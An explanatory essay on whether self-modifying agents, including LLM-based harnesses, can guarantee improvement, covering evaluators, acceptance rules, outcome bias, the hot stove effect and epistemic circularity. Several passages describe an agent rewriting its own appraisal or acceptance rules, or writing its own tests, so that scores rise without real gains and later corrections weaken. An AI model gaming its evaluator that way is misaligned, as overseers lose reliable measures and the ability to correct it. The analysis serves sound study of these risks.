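# Can an agent that revises its own rules guarantee that it improves?

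## How an agent revises its own rules

A self-modifying agent is a person, an organisation or a computer program that acts on rules and changes them in light of the results. Most of these rules are heuristics, or rules of thumb, which lead to a good action often enough to be worth keeping but fail in some cases. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug after several bad reactions has modified herself in this sense, and so has a program that rewrites part of its own code. Philosophers, logicians, statisticians and software engineers have all asked when such changes leave the agent better off, but they mean different things by "better off".

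Only lasting changes count as self-modification. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally for programs built around a large language model. It writes the agent at time t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ is the model's numerical parameters and Σₜ is everything around the model, including instructions, memory, tools and control logic. The agent also has a passing state, such as a half-finished plan, which it drops when the task ends. Self-improvement is a change to the pair caused by the agent's own activity. For example, a driver who turns round at a blocked street changes only her passing state, unless she also removes the street permanently from her list of usable routes, which would be self-modification.

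The idea of a program that revises its own rules is older than language models. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program improved its play from results, but its way of learning stayed the same, as Ren and colleagues point out in their history of the field. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, stored its heuristics as code that it could edit and test like anything else it worked on. It also depended heavily on its user to read the results and remove the bad heuristics by hand.

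### The loop in six steps

For example, a program that routes a delivery van around a city might have a few dozen rules and the option to revise one after each delivery.

1. The program acts on a rule. A parcel for the harbour comes in at half past four, and the rule for late afternoons sends the van round the ring road.
2. It records the outcome: 41 minutes, six minutes late.
3. It appraises the rule. From this trip and earlier ones it judges how well the ring-road rule has done, and it makes that judgement with rules that may themselves be wrong.
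4. It proposes a change, say to use the ring road only until four o'clock.
5. It accepts or rejects the proposal. An acceptance rule might run the old and the new version against the traffic data for the last 200 harbour trips and keep whichever has the lower average time.
6. It continues with the program that results. If it accepted the change, the next delivery, the next record and the next proposal all come from the altered program.

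The evaluator is whatever produces the appraisal in step three, such as a test suite, a reward signal, a second model that acts as judge, or the agent's own reasoning. Papers on current self-modifying programs divide the loop differently. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses four stages (diagnose, propose, validate, deploy) and includes acting and recording in the diagnosis. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes steps five and six as a single line: if the change c passes validation, then Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ⊕ c, the old agent with the change applied, and otherwise Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ.

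The subscript in that line matters because each round starts from whatever the previous round left behind, so a bad change at round three affects the evidence and the proposals at round four. The agent can often restore an earlier version of itself, but *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that this doesn't recover the resources already used or the opportunities that lay on a different path. For example, the courier can reinstate the old ring-road rule in a second, but that won't bring back the customer who left in the meantime.

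### When the appraising and accepting rules can change too

In ordinary machine learning, a program such as a spam filter repeatedly makes a guess, compares it with the right label and adjusts its weights. But a programmer decides beforehand what counts as an error, how an error changes the weights and which kinds of filter training can produce. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, observe that classical learning theory typically takes this machinery as given, whereas a self-modifying agent may change it too. They group the possible changes by the part of the agent affected: the update rule, the range of rules the agent can represent, the way information flows through it, the computing substrate and memory it runs on, and the mechanism that selects and approves further changes.

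A change to that last item differs in kind from a change of route. If the courier program changes its ring-road rule, anyone can still use the old measure to compare late deliveries before and after. If it changes its appraisal so that a delivery no longer counts as late when the customer kept the driver waiting at the door, the share of late deliveries drops although no van has moved any faster. The new way of counting may be the right one, since the route didn't cause the wait, but the drop is no evidence for that. If the program changes its acceptance rule to keep a change after 20 trips instead of 200, bad changes of all kinds get in more easily, and one of them may loosen the acceptance rule further.

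In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) insist that "better" always means better according to some evaluator. Their central division is between systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator, which they call convergent, and systems that also change the criteria, which they call "divergent in principle". These labels are not proven results, since a fixed evaluator can steer an agent steadily towards something useless, and new criteria can improve on old ones. Nearly all the work they survey uses a fixed evaluator, as does *Self-Harness* (2026), in which a language-model program edits the code around the model while the evaluator and the benchmark stay the same.

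Proposals differ on whether the evaluator should stay fixed. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that a loop designed once by humans will not sustain improvement for long, because the agent will meet new kinds of task that the loop was not designed for and may outgrow the loop even on familiar ones. They want agents to evaluate and redirect their own learning, with humans sharing some of the work. Wu and colleagues instead put the evaluator, the test data and the acceptance rule in a protected layer that no proposed change can rewrite, because their guarantee assumes that this layer works as intended. A change to the layer itself needs a separate argument. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent free to change which edits it accepts can maintain its short-term performance while making later corrections less effective.

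Liu and van der Schaar make a good case that a fixed appraisal becomes outdated, but their argument doesn't guarantee that the agent's replacement will be more accurate. Guaranteeing improvement requires a fixed measure, and what it measures may stop being worth measuring.

### True performance and score

True performance is how well the agent really does at what matters, over all the cases it will meet. Cai and colleagues give a definition that serves well here. Let r(t, o) be a reward between 0 and 1 for outcome o on task t. For the courier, r is 1 if the parcel arrives on time and 0 if it arrives late. Write V(A, t) for the average reward of agent A on task t over everything that chance might do, since the same parcel on the same route can be punctual on Monday and late on Tuesday. True performance is then

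J(A) = the average of V(A, t) over all tasks t, each weighted by how often it comes up.

A change is an improvement when the changed agent has a higher J than the agent it replaces. The score is the finite stand-in. The program tries n deliveries and takes the mean of the rewards it got:

score(A) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n.

No one can measure J directly, because it averages over parcels that no one has posted yet and traffic that hasn't formed. Even for past deliveries, the program recorded only one of several possible outcomes. Wu and colleagues point out that once the old version and the candidate are given, the difference in their true performance is a definite number, but the algorithm has no access to it.

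Suppose the present rule gets 80% of parcels there on time and a proposed rule would get 75%. If the agent tries each rule on 100 separate deliveries, the worse rule will score strictly higher about one time in six. With 1,000 deliveries each, that happens about once in 300 comparisons. More data therefore shrinks the part of the gap between score and true performance that comes from chance. But if every test trip took place in summer, or if the score ignores broken parcels, even a million more trips of the same sort won't remove the resulting error.

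Wang and colleagues give a separate name, utility, to the number an agent uses to decide whether to change itself. Utility may combine test results with running costs and other constraints, and they don't assume that it tracks the true error rate. An agent can therefore be right that a change raises its utility and still do worse at its job.

### Four meanings of "guaranteed improvement"

The most demanding meaning is *certain improvement*, which means that every change the agent accepts raises J. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite yields higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The proof starts from axioms about the hardware, the environment and the utility function, so the improvement is only as certain as those axioms. If one of the courier's axioms is that the ring road never floods,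 a rewrite backed by a valid proof could still send the van into floodwater.

*Probable improvement* is a slightly weaker standard: with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change helps, where δ is a small number chosen in advance, such as 0.05. Wu and colleagues aim for this with statistical tests instead of proofs, and their δ covers the whole run. If an agent instead allowed a 5% risk of wrongful acceptance for each proposal, and independently tested 100 useless proposals at that full risk, the chance of accepting at least one would be over 99%. Cai and colleagues also start with a bound for each step, but they make claims about the whole sequence only if those bounds add up to a small total.

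A guarantee of *eventual reliability* means that after some round N, the agent always performs to a given standard. Before then, it may get worse any number of times. The guarantee needn't specify N, and the agent may have no way to tell that N has passed, so a courier firm with only this guarantee couldn't promise anything about this winter's deliveries.

*Near-best performance* compares the agent with the rules available to it. Learning theorists have a standard form of it, known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct", and Wang and colleagues build on it. Let H be the family of rules the agent can choose from and R(h) the true error rate of rule h. Given enough examples, the rule ĥ that the agent picks satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

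R(ĥ) ≤ (lowest error rate achievable in H) + ε.

The best rule in H may be poor. If all the courier's rules use roads, and the only quick way across the harbour is the ferry, the program can satisfy the inequality and still be late every day. It may even finish worse than it started, by up to ε. The number of examples it needs also depends on H, which is a problem for an agent that can enlarge H as it goes along.

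Certain improvement implies probable improvement, since whatever always holds also holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Neither implies eventual reliability, nor does eventual reliability imply either of them. An agent that never accepts any change trivially has certain improvement, but if it starts with bad rules, it will never be reliable. An agent that makes 100 harmful changes and then permanently adopts an excellent set of rules has eventual reliability, but neither certain nor probable improvement. A claim that a program "provably improves" therefore means little unless it specifies which of the four guarantees was proved.

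### Soundness and completeness

An acceptance rule is sound if it never accepts a change that doesn't help, and complete if it never rejects one that does. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer writing in Communications of the ACM, illustrates both kinds of failure with bank cards. Newspapers criticize banks for letting fraud through, while the same banks refuse an honest customer's card because he is travelling.

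Either property is easy to get alone. An acceptance rule that rejects every proposal is sound, because it never accepts a change that isn't an improvement. A rule that accepts every proposal is complete, because it never rejects an improvement. The courier program could follow either rule without examining any deliveries.

Real acceptance rules fall somewhere in between. Suppose the courier considers 100 changes, of which 30 would help, and accepts 25, of which 20 help. It has wrongly accepted five changes and wrongly rejected ten. Meyer's graded version of soundness is the share of acceptances that are correct, here 20 out of 25. That figure alone makes the rule look better than it is because it leaves out the ten missed improvements, so Wu and colleagues want the risk of wrong acceptances judged together with the power to accept good changes and the resources that checking takes.

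Both properties also depend on what one counts as desirable, which Meyer says people often overlook. A fraud check that sometimes refuses a legitimate purchase is incomplete from the bank's side, but unsound for a customer who regards the card as a right to pay. The same disagreement can arise over the courier's revisions. Wu and colleagues count a change with no effect as a wrongful acceptance, whereas an engineer tidying up the code might welcome it. The problem is worse if "improvement" means a higher score on the test trips, because a rule that compares those scores is then sound and complete by definition, yet guarantees nothing about J.

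Certain improvement is soundness with respect to J, and probable improvement is soundness except in a fraction δ of possible runs. Eventual reliability and near-best performance also require some completeness, because an agent that starts badly has to accept good changes to improve. Meyer cites Rice's theorem, from computability theory, for the claim that no analysis can be both sound and complete on any sufficiently interesting problem. Schmidhuber's machine gives up completeness, since it must skip every improvement that it can't prove. An agent that learns from deliveries also has only finite evidence, and it may be able to rewrite the rules by which it weighs that evidence. Which of the four guarantees can such an agent have, on what assumptions, and what must remain outside its control for the guarantee to hold?

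## What the record of past outcomes shows about a rule

The agent can judge a rule only from a record of what happened. One line of the courier program's record might contain the destination, the time of day, the rule that chose the route and whether the parcel arrived on time. It doesn't contain the probability that the parcel would arrive on time, how long another route would have taken, or any sign of whether next month's traffic will be similar. Each of these gaps can lead the agent to keep the wrong rule, and collecting more lines doesn't fill all of them.

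### Good rules that lose and bad rules that win

Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, imagines a choice between $1 for certain and a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $100. For someone who cares only about money and doesn't mind risk, the ticket is the better choice, because it is worth $10 on average. But nine times out of ten it pays nothing, and anyone who then concludes that choosing it was a mistake commits the "bad-outcomes-bad-decision" fallacy. The converse fallacy is to infer a good decision from a good outcome. If the chance of winning were only one in a thousand, the ticket would be worth ten cents on average, and choosing it over the dollar would be a bad decision even if it won.

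People reason in both of these ways even when they know the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 short medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students rated this case twice, far apart in the questionnaire. They gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same. The gap averaged 0.70 across all seven matched pairs of cases. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to affect such ratings. Seven said no, yet those seven also gave higher ratings after successes.

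Perhaps the students took "quality of the decision" to include its outcome. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking another group to predict the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100 and leaving out anyone who thought the outcome should count. A small gap of 3.4 points remained.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to an agent that revises its rules, because the person being judged could learn from experience. They asked 111 students to imagine a partner who twice picks a deck of cards, with $20 for each of them if the next card is red. One deck is half red, and the other is a mystery deck whose mix is unknown. In one version, the partner starts with the mystery deck and then switches. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red ones, and makes less sense after a red card. But students put more trust in the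 partner who switched after a red card and won again than in the one who switched after a black card and lost again. After the two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them, and only one became less willing. After the two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 participants said a rater should ignore the outcome, and even among them the gap was 0.75. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so unlike the earlier students, they weren't violating their own standards.

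All these experiments concern other people's decisions, and Baron and Hershey didn't test whether people judge their own the same way. Some evidence from sport suggests that luck also leads people to change what they do. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Lefgren, Platt and Price, who found that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even a narrow one from which they can learn almost nothing.

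Ignoring outcomes altogether would also be a mistake. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is evidence when it helps to estimate the odds for similar decisions later, as a card from the mystery deck does. The courier program will use the same rule again, so its results are evidence in this sense. But one result should change its estimate only slightly. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that the rule succeeds 60% of the time and a 50% probability that the rule succeeds 50% of the time. After one punctual delivery, the probability of the 60% success rate should rise to about 55%, and after one late delivery it should instead fall to about 44%.

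### Judging the rule apart from the act

A good rule can lead to a bad act even when luck plays no part. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes a traveller who books the first hotel she finds that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. The rule saves her hours of searching. One day it leads her to reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. She had more reason to book the excellent room, and would probably change her booking if someone pointed this out.

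Herbert Simon, who founded the study of decisions under limited time and computing power, called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the booking was rational because the rule was. Thorstad assesses the two separately, and by that standard the traveller used a good rule to make a poor booking. The booking is rational if no other booking had higher expected value, and using the rule is rational if no other way of deciding had higher expected value once the effort of deciding is included.

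This separation lets a self-modifying agent correct the record of a rule's results without deleting the rule. It also affects what the agent has to record. If the courier program logs only driving time, a procedure that spends five minutes comparing routes to save two minutes on the road will look like an improvement. If the agent records its mistakes but not the time a rule saves, a rule that saves effort will always look worse than it is.

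### Rules that the agent stops using

The courier program gets results only for the rules it uses. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) shows how this turns bad luck into a lasting bias called the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. An agent tries a new option a few times, and by chance the results are better or worse than the option's true average. If they are better, the agent continues, and later results bring its estimate back down. If they are worse, the agent stops and gets no further results, so its estimate stays too low.

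Suppose the courier's old rule gets 50% of parcels there on time and a new one would get 60%. The program gives the new rule three trials and drops it for good after two or more failures. If the trials are independent, the probability of dropping the better rule is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352.

In more than a third of cases, then, the program permanently loses an improvement that would have prevented 100 late parcels in every 1,000, and nothing in its record will later reveal the mistake. When it drops the rule, the record shows either one success in three or none. The average success rate in these cases is 27%, although the rule's true rate is 60%. Suppose many courier firms run the same trial, and those that keep the rule use it long enough to measure its success rate accurately. The average success rate in the firms' records will be about 48%, which makes the new rule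 look worse than the old one.

A bad rule that passes the trial stays in use, so the program can continue to observe its failures. If the new rule succeeds only 40% of the time, the probability that it gets the two or more successes it needs to pass is 0.352, the same as the probability that the trial rejects the good rule. But the chance that it delivers at least 50 of its next 100 parcels on time is only about 3%, so a program that continues to check will almost always catch it.

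Wrongly dropping the good rule is a failure of completeness, and it can prevent the program from achieving eventual reliability. If the standard is 55% of parcels on time and only the new rule meets it, this program has a 35% chance of never meeting the standard.

The bias occurs even if an agent only uses a rule less after poor results, rather than dropping it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers a learner trying an option whose payoffs follow a bell curve with a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the first two payoffs average above zero, and once more otherwise. The average of all the learner's payoffs is −0.141 in expectation, and is negative for 59% of learners.

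The reason is how much each start gets diluted. Two results that average +1 add up to 2, and ten further results with an expected total of zero bring the average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. Two results that average −1 get only one further result, which leaves an expected average of −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally common, but the bad ones keep more of their weight. For k first trials, h more after a good start, l more after a bad one, and a standard deviation of σ, the expected error is

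−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)).

The error grows with σ, so it is larger for an option with erratic results than for a steady one of the same average quality. It disappears when h equals l. If the learner gave the disappointing option five more trials instead of one, the error would shrink from −0.141 to −0.034.

More careful statistics don't fully solve the problem, because they can't supply the missing results. Denrell also examines learners who update by Bayes' theorem and so take the number of trials into account. Their beliefs are correct on average across all learners. But if they sample more after a good start, and both payoffs and prior beliefs follow a bell curve, more than half of them still end up with an estimate below the average.

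The research summary *Hot Stove Effect* lists several findings about people that fit this account. Dittmar and Duchin found that managers who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. This may be because they avoided experiences that would have corrected their pessimism, although a bankruptcy could make someone cautious for other reasons. Trust fits the mechanism more closely, because people who wrongly believe strangers are untrustworthy avoid dealing with them and so never find out they were wrong.

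Self-modifying programs can also abandon a good idea after one bad result. *VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong et al., 2026) studies a program in which one model repeatedly edits the code around a second model that answers questions about videos. The program continued with an idea 77% of the time after the idea won a test, and 8% of the time after it lost or tied. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a loss is evidence against an idea. But the tests detected fewer than 20% of real one-point gains, so the program probably abandoned many good ideas because of one noisy result.

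### When the world changes

So far each rule has had a fixed success rate. Suppose the courier delivered 80% of 300 parcels on time using the ring-road rule, and then a bridge closed and the rate fell to 40%. After another 100 deliveries, the full record would still show 70%, while the last 50 deliveries would show something near 40%. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a study of how organisations learn, accordingly favours choosing policy-makers on shorter performance histories, particularly when conditions change quickly.

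But with a short history, luck becomes a problem again. If a rule has a steady 80% success rate, there is about a 9% chance that 13 or fewer of 20 parcels will arrive on time, so a program that uses only the last 20 deliveries will often detect a decline that hasn't happened. The right length of history depends on how quickly the world changes, and the agent has to estimate that rate from the same record.

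Change also affects rules the agent has dropped, including those it was right to drop. Suppose the program gave up on the harbour ferry when it ran once an hour, and the ferry now runs every ten minutes. The program can't discover this from deliveries by road, however many it makes. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models an extreme version, in which every acceptance makes the decision-maker's information more precise and every rejection resets it to a baseline. An agent in that position has to start its trials again if it reconsiders an option it rejected.

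### Trying dropped rules again

More deliveries under the present rule reduce the effect of luck on that rule's measured success rate, and recent ones help detect a decline. The program learns nothing from them about rules it no longer uses. To learn more about those rules, it has to explore rather than look at the old record again. Exploring means deliberately using a rule that currently looks worse to find out whether it is.

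The courier program could, for example, give every dropped rule a second set of three trials. The chance of rejecting the 60% rule both times is 0.352², or about 12%, instead of 35%. But with two chances to pass, the 40% rule's probability of passing at least once rises from 35% to 58%. Denrell and March describe a general form of this trade-off, in which slower adaptation, less precise adaptation and less reliable memory all make an agent more willing to take up risky and new options, but also more likely to persist with poor ones. An agent that forgets past results tries its old rules again, including the bad ones.

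Retrying a dropped rule also lowers expected performance whenever that rule really is worse. If the program uses the 40% rule for one delivery in 20, it makes 50 retrials in 1,000 deliveries and can expect five extra late parcels. If it never discovered the 60% rule, it could expect 100 extra late parcels over the same period. Some exploration is therefore clearly worthwhile, although 50 trials won't always be enough to distinguish a 60% rule from a 50% one, and the program can expect more late parcels for as long as it keeps trying worse rules. Learning theorists would count these extra late parcels as part of the program's regret, which is its total shortfall against the best rule available.

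Lin and colleagues revised their program to include exploration. The new version starts with experiments that vary each part of the code, and it tries every kind of change before concentrating on the most promising. It scored 6.2% higher in relative terms on questions it hadn't seen. The new version also hid the test questions from the model that proposes the edits, so this figure doesn't measure the benefit of exploration alone.

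Sometimes an agent can learn about an unused option without running its own trial. An investor who decides against buying a share can still look up its price a year later. *Hot Stove Effect* points out that friends and employers often expose people to things they would have avoided. Learning in these ways matters most when a failed trial does serious harm. A doctor who has stopped prescribing a drug after several bad reactions can't test her decision by giving it to a few more patients to see who falls ill. If other doctors haven't all stopped for the same reason, she can look at the results of those who still prescribe it.

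## Why judging past success is itself a fallible judgement

A doctor who looks up her colleagues' results still has to interpret them. She has to decide whether a rash two weeks after the first dose counts as a bad reaction, how many mild rashes are as bad as one untreated infection, and whether the drug or the patient's new soap caused the rash. She makes these judgements using rules of thumb, which can be as wrong as her rule about the drug.

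The courier program makes similar decisions in every line of its record. Suppose it sent 100 parcels to the harbour last month, all promised by five o'clock. By the van's clock, the driver handed 70 to the addressee before five, left 15 with a neighbour before five, and was late with the other 15. The route's success rate is 85% if leaving a parcel with a neighbour counts as delivery, and 70% if it doesn't. If the clock runs ten minutes slow, so that 12 of those 85 parcels arrived just after five, the 85% becomes 73%. Whichever figure is right, the ring-road rule may deserve little credit for it, because the roads were empty during the school holidays.

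The program settles these questions with rules for reading the clock, deciding what counts as delivery and assigning causes. To test those rules, it would naturally check how well they have worked so far, which again means judging past success.

### Checking a source against itself

Philosophers usually discuss this problem for the senses, because people rely on them to check almost everything else. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) asks how anyone could have good reason to think that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. The simplest method is to check its track record. For example, Ann believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and Ben looks out and sees one. They check many other beliefs this way, find that 97% were true, and conclude that perception is reliable.

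But Ben used his own eyes to check Ann's. A camera wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to look at the photographs. Less direct evidence that the senses are reliable has the same weakness. People who trust their senses can predict and control much of what happens around them, and different observers usually agree. But people have to look to find out whether a prediction came true, and listen to find out whether other observers agree.

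In ordinary circular reasoning, the conclusion is one of the premises. Ben's premises are about goldfinches and trees, and none is about reliability. His argument is still circular, because he could accept those premises only by relying on his senses. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. He thinks memory, introspection and reasoning probably have the same problem, although he doesn't claim to have proved that no argument could avoid it.

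Alston still defends track-record arguments. Suppose that when something looks like a goldfinch to Ben, and he has no particular reason for doubt, he is justified in believing that it is one. Then he needn't first justify the claim that his eyes are reliable. His premises are justified, so the argument can justify its conclusion. Some philosophers object that looking justifies a belief only if one also has a justified belief that looking is reliable. Alston replies that the same demand would then apply to the combination, so Ben would need a justified belief that looking plus this extra belief is reliable, and so on forever. Some condition must eventually be enough simply because it holds, and Alston sees no reason why the first condition, that the bird looks like a goldfinch and Ben has no particular reason for doubt, shouldn't be enough.

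Alston acknowledges that this defence has limits. A track-record argument can't persuade someone who really doubts her senses, because she won't accept the premises. He also accepts that no one can have what he calls fully reflective justification, which means showing that a belief is justified, then showing the same for every belief used to show it, until nothing is left unexamined. People have only a few sources of belief, so they soon have to rely on the one they were trying to justify. Alston compares this to tying something down with a rope. We can tie down any belief as securely as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* builds on his remarks to argue that accepting circular arguments has even worse consequences than he thought.

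Alston's two conclusions create a dilemma for a self-modifying agent. If its acceptance rule requires fully reflective justification, it will reject every change, which is sound but useless. A program that adopts only changes it can prove beneficial faces a related obstacle, because Löb's theorem limits its ability to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. If the rule instead lets the agent trust any source it has no reason to doubt, the agent can judge that a worthless instrument has a perfect record.

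### An instrument checked against its own readings

Jonathan Vogel described such a record in 2000, and Titelbaum (2010) goes through it step by step in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne has never tested her car's fuel gauge. The gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to believe or doubt that it is. One morning she sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She infers from these two beliefs that the reading matched the tank this time. She does the same every morning, whatever the reading, and after several weeks she concludes that the gauge is always right. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

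Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, so on this view each of her daily conclusions is justified, and her final conclusion seems to be justified too. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the agent is justified in thinking the source reliable. Yet if Roxanne must first know that her sources are reliable, it is hard to see how she could find out. Wright (2011) discusses this dilemma in *Frictional Coherentism* and points out that knowledge of perception's reliability would have to come from perception itself.

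Some arithmetic shows what is missing from Roxanne's log. Simplify the gauge so that it reads only "full" or "not full", and let r be the probability that a reading is right. She wants to know whether r is 0.99, which would make it an excellent gauge, or 0.5, which would make it no better than a coin toss. Since she finds out what is in the tank by reading the gauge, the log will show n matches in n trials either way:

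P(n matches | r = 0.99) / P(n matches | r = 0.5) = 1 / 1 = 1.

This quotient is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds that Roxanne gave the two possibilities beforehand by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves her where she started, whether n is ten or ten thousand. Now suppose she uses a perfectly accurate dipstick to check the tank on ten mornings, and the gauge is right each time. The ratio is then

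0.99¹⁰ / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 926.

If she began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely, she should now be about 99.9% confident that the gauge is the excellent one.

A gauge reading can be good evidence about a tank and also evidence against the gauge. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the gauge works perfectly and a 10% chance that it is stuck on "full", and that the tank is full on half of all mornings. Before Roxanne looks, the probability that the tank is full is 50%, and the probability that the reading will match the tank is 95%. When she sees "full", the first probability rises to 91%, but the second falls to 91%, because a stuck gauge reads "full" every morning and a working one does so on only half of them. If the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, it follows that the reading matches the tank, yet seeing the reading makes both premises more probable and the conclusion less probable.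 Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, calls this effect C-lowering, where C is the conclusion.

Titelbaum locates the fault in the design of the inquiry. Roxanne could know before the first reading that nothing in her procedure would ever count against the gauge. He calls an inquiry into a claim "no-lose" if three conditions hold:

1. The agent has no justification for the claim beforehand.
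2. She knows that the inquiry won't give her justification for rejecting it.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, the inquiry will give her justification for accepting it.

Titelbaum's other example is a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening telling stories of his conquests, using true stories if he has any and inventing convincing ones if he doesn't. The jester obeys, and all his stories happen to be true. Titelbaum thinks it would be absurd for the king to gain a justified belief just by ordering favourable evidence, and he rejects any theory of justification that allows it.

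Several kinds of theory avoid the absurdity. Some deny that people are ever justified in believing anything, though few would want to accept that. Others deny that whatever follows from justified beliefs is itself justified, which would stop Roxanne from drawing a conclusion about the gauge from her beliefs about the tank. Crispin Wright's theory requires evidence that a gauge is reliable, but lets people trust a few basic sources, such as perception, without such evidence. Titelbaum also proves that, given some plausible further assumptions, no-lose inquiries are impossible if agents can always tell when they lack justification. If Roxanne could notice at the end that she still had no justification for trusting the gauge, that would be evidence against the gauge, and the inquiry would no longer be no-lose.

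His diagnosis implies that before the courier program checks a rule, it should make sure the check could fail. Suppose the rule takes a scan at the door to mean that the customer received the parcel. If the program checks the rule against a list of delivered parcels that it compiled from those same scans, no result could count against the rule. The same can happen when a program writes its own tests. Even a check that could fail may provide little evidence. If a good rule passes 99% of the time and a useless one passes 98% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, so it barely raises the probability that the rule is good.

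### Whether doubts about doubts add up

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, Book 1, Part 4, Section 1), David Hume pointed out that people make mistakes in applying the rules of arithmetic, even though the rules themselves are certain. A merchant who adds up a long column of figures should therefore be less than certain of the total, and he has to judge how reliable he is at adding. That judgement is also fallible, so he has to judge how reliable he is at judging his own reliability, and so on without end. Hume argued that each new doubt further weakens the original belief, until nothing remains of it.

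If each judgement keeps 95% of the confidence left by the one before, about 60% remains after ten judgements (0.95¹⁰) and less than 1% after a hundred. An agent that appraised its rules and then kept appraising its own appraisals would end up believing nothing. Hume didn't think this happens to anyone, because he held that nature compels us to judge just as it compels us to breathe. He took the argument to show that belief doesn't rest on reasoning alone.

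The calculation multiplies the wrong thing, however. The product 0.95¹⁰ is the probability that ten independent judgements are all correct, and the merchant's total can be right even if some of his judgements about himself are wrong. Suppose the courier program is 95% confident that a new rule is better than the old one, and then considers a 5% chance that it made this comparison incompetently. If an incompetent comparison would leave the question at even odds, its confidence should be

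0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.9275,

which is higher than the 0.9025 that multiplication gives. Repeating this step would take the program towards 50%, which is ignorance, and not towards zero. If the original 95% already allowed for the chance of incompetence, there is nothing to subtract at all.

Doubt about an estimate can also go in either direction. If the program estimates that a rule succeeds 95% of the time, but assigns equal probability to true rates of 92% and 98%, the average is still 95%. The doubt does affect how much new evidence should move the estimate. For example, 19 out of 20 parcels arriving on time and 1,900 out of 2,000 both give a rate of 95%. After five more parcels, all late, the rate drops to 76% for the short record but stays at almost 95% for the long one.

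So higher-order doubt needn't destroy confidence, though it should sometimes lower it. If the program finds that it often records late parcels as punctual and never makes the opposite mistake, it should reduce its estimate. Even then, a long series of doubts can have a limited effect. If the first doubt removes 5% of the remaining confidence, the second 2.5%, and each later one half the percentage of the one before, about 90% of the original confidence is left after infinitely many doubts. The agent still has to judge the size and direction of its errors, because this arithmetic doesn't determine them.

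### Certainty about one's own calibration

Even a program that keeps its probabilities consistent can misjudge its past success. The statistician A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that such a program, called a coherent Bayesian, will be far too sure that it is well calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain, on 70% of the days for which she forecasts 70%, and so on. She is a coherent Bayesian if she has probabilities for every possible sequence of wet and dry days, they obey the laws of probability, and she updates them by Bayes' theorem as she observes the weather.

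Write pᵢ for her forecast for day i, and let xᵢ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Choose some of the days by any fixed rule that uses only what she knew beforehand, such as all the days for which she forecasts about 30%. Provided the rule never runs out of days, she assigns probability 1 to the following:

the average of (xᵢ − pᵢ) over the first n chosen days approaches 0 as n grows.

Each forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of what will happen, given everything so far. Every error therefore has an expected value of zero under her own probabilities, whatever the earlier errors were, and errors of this kind average out in the long run.

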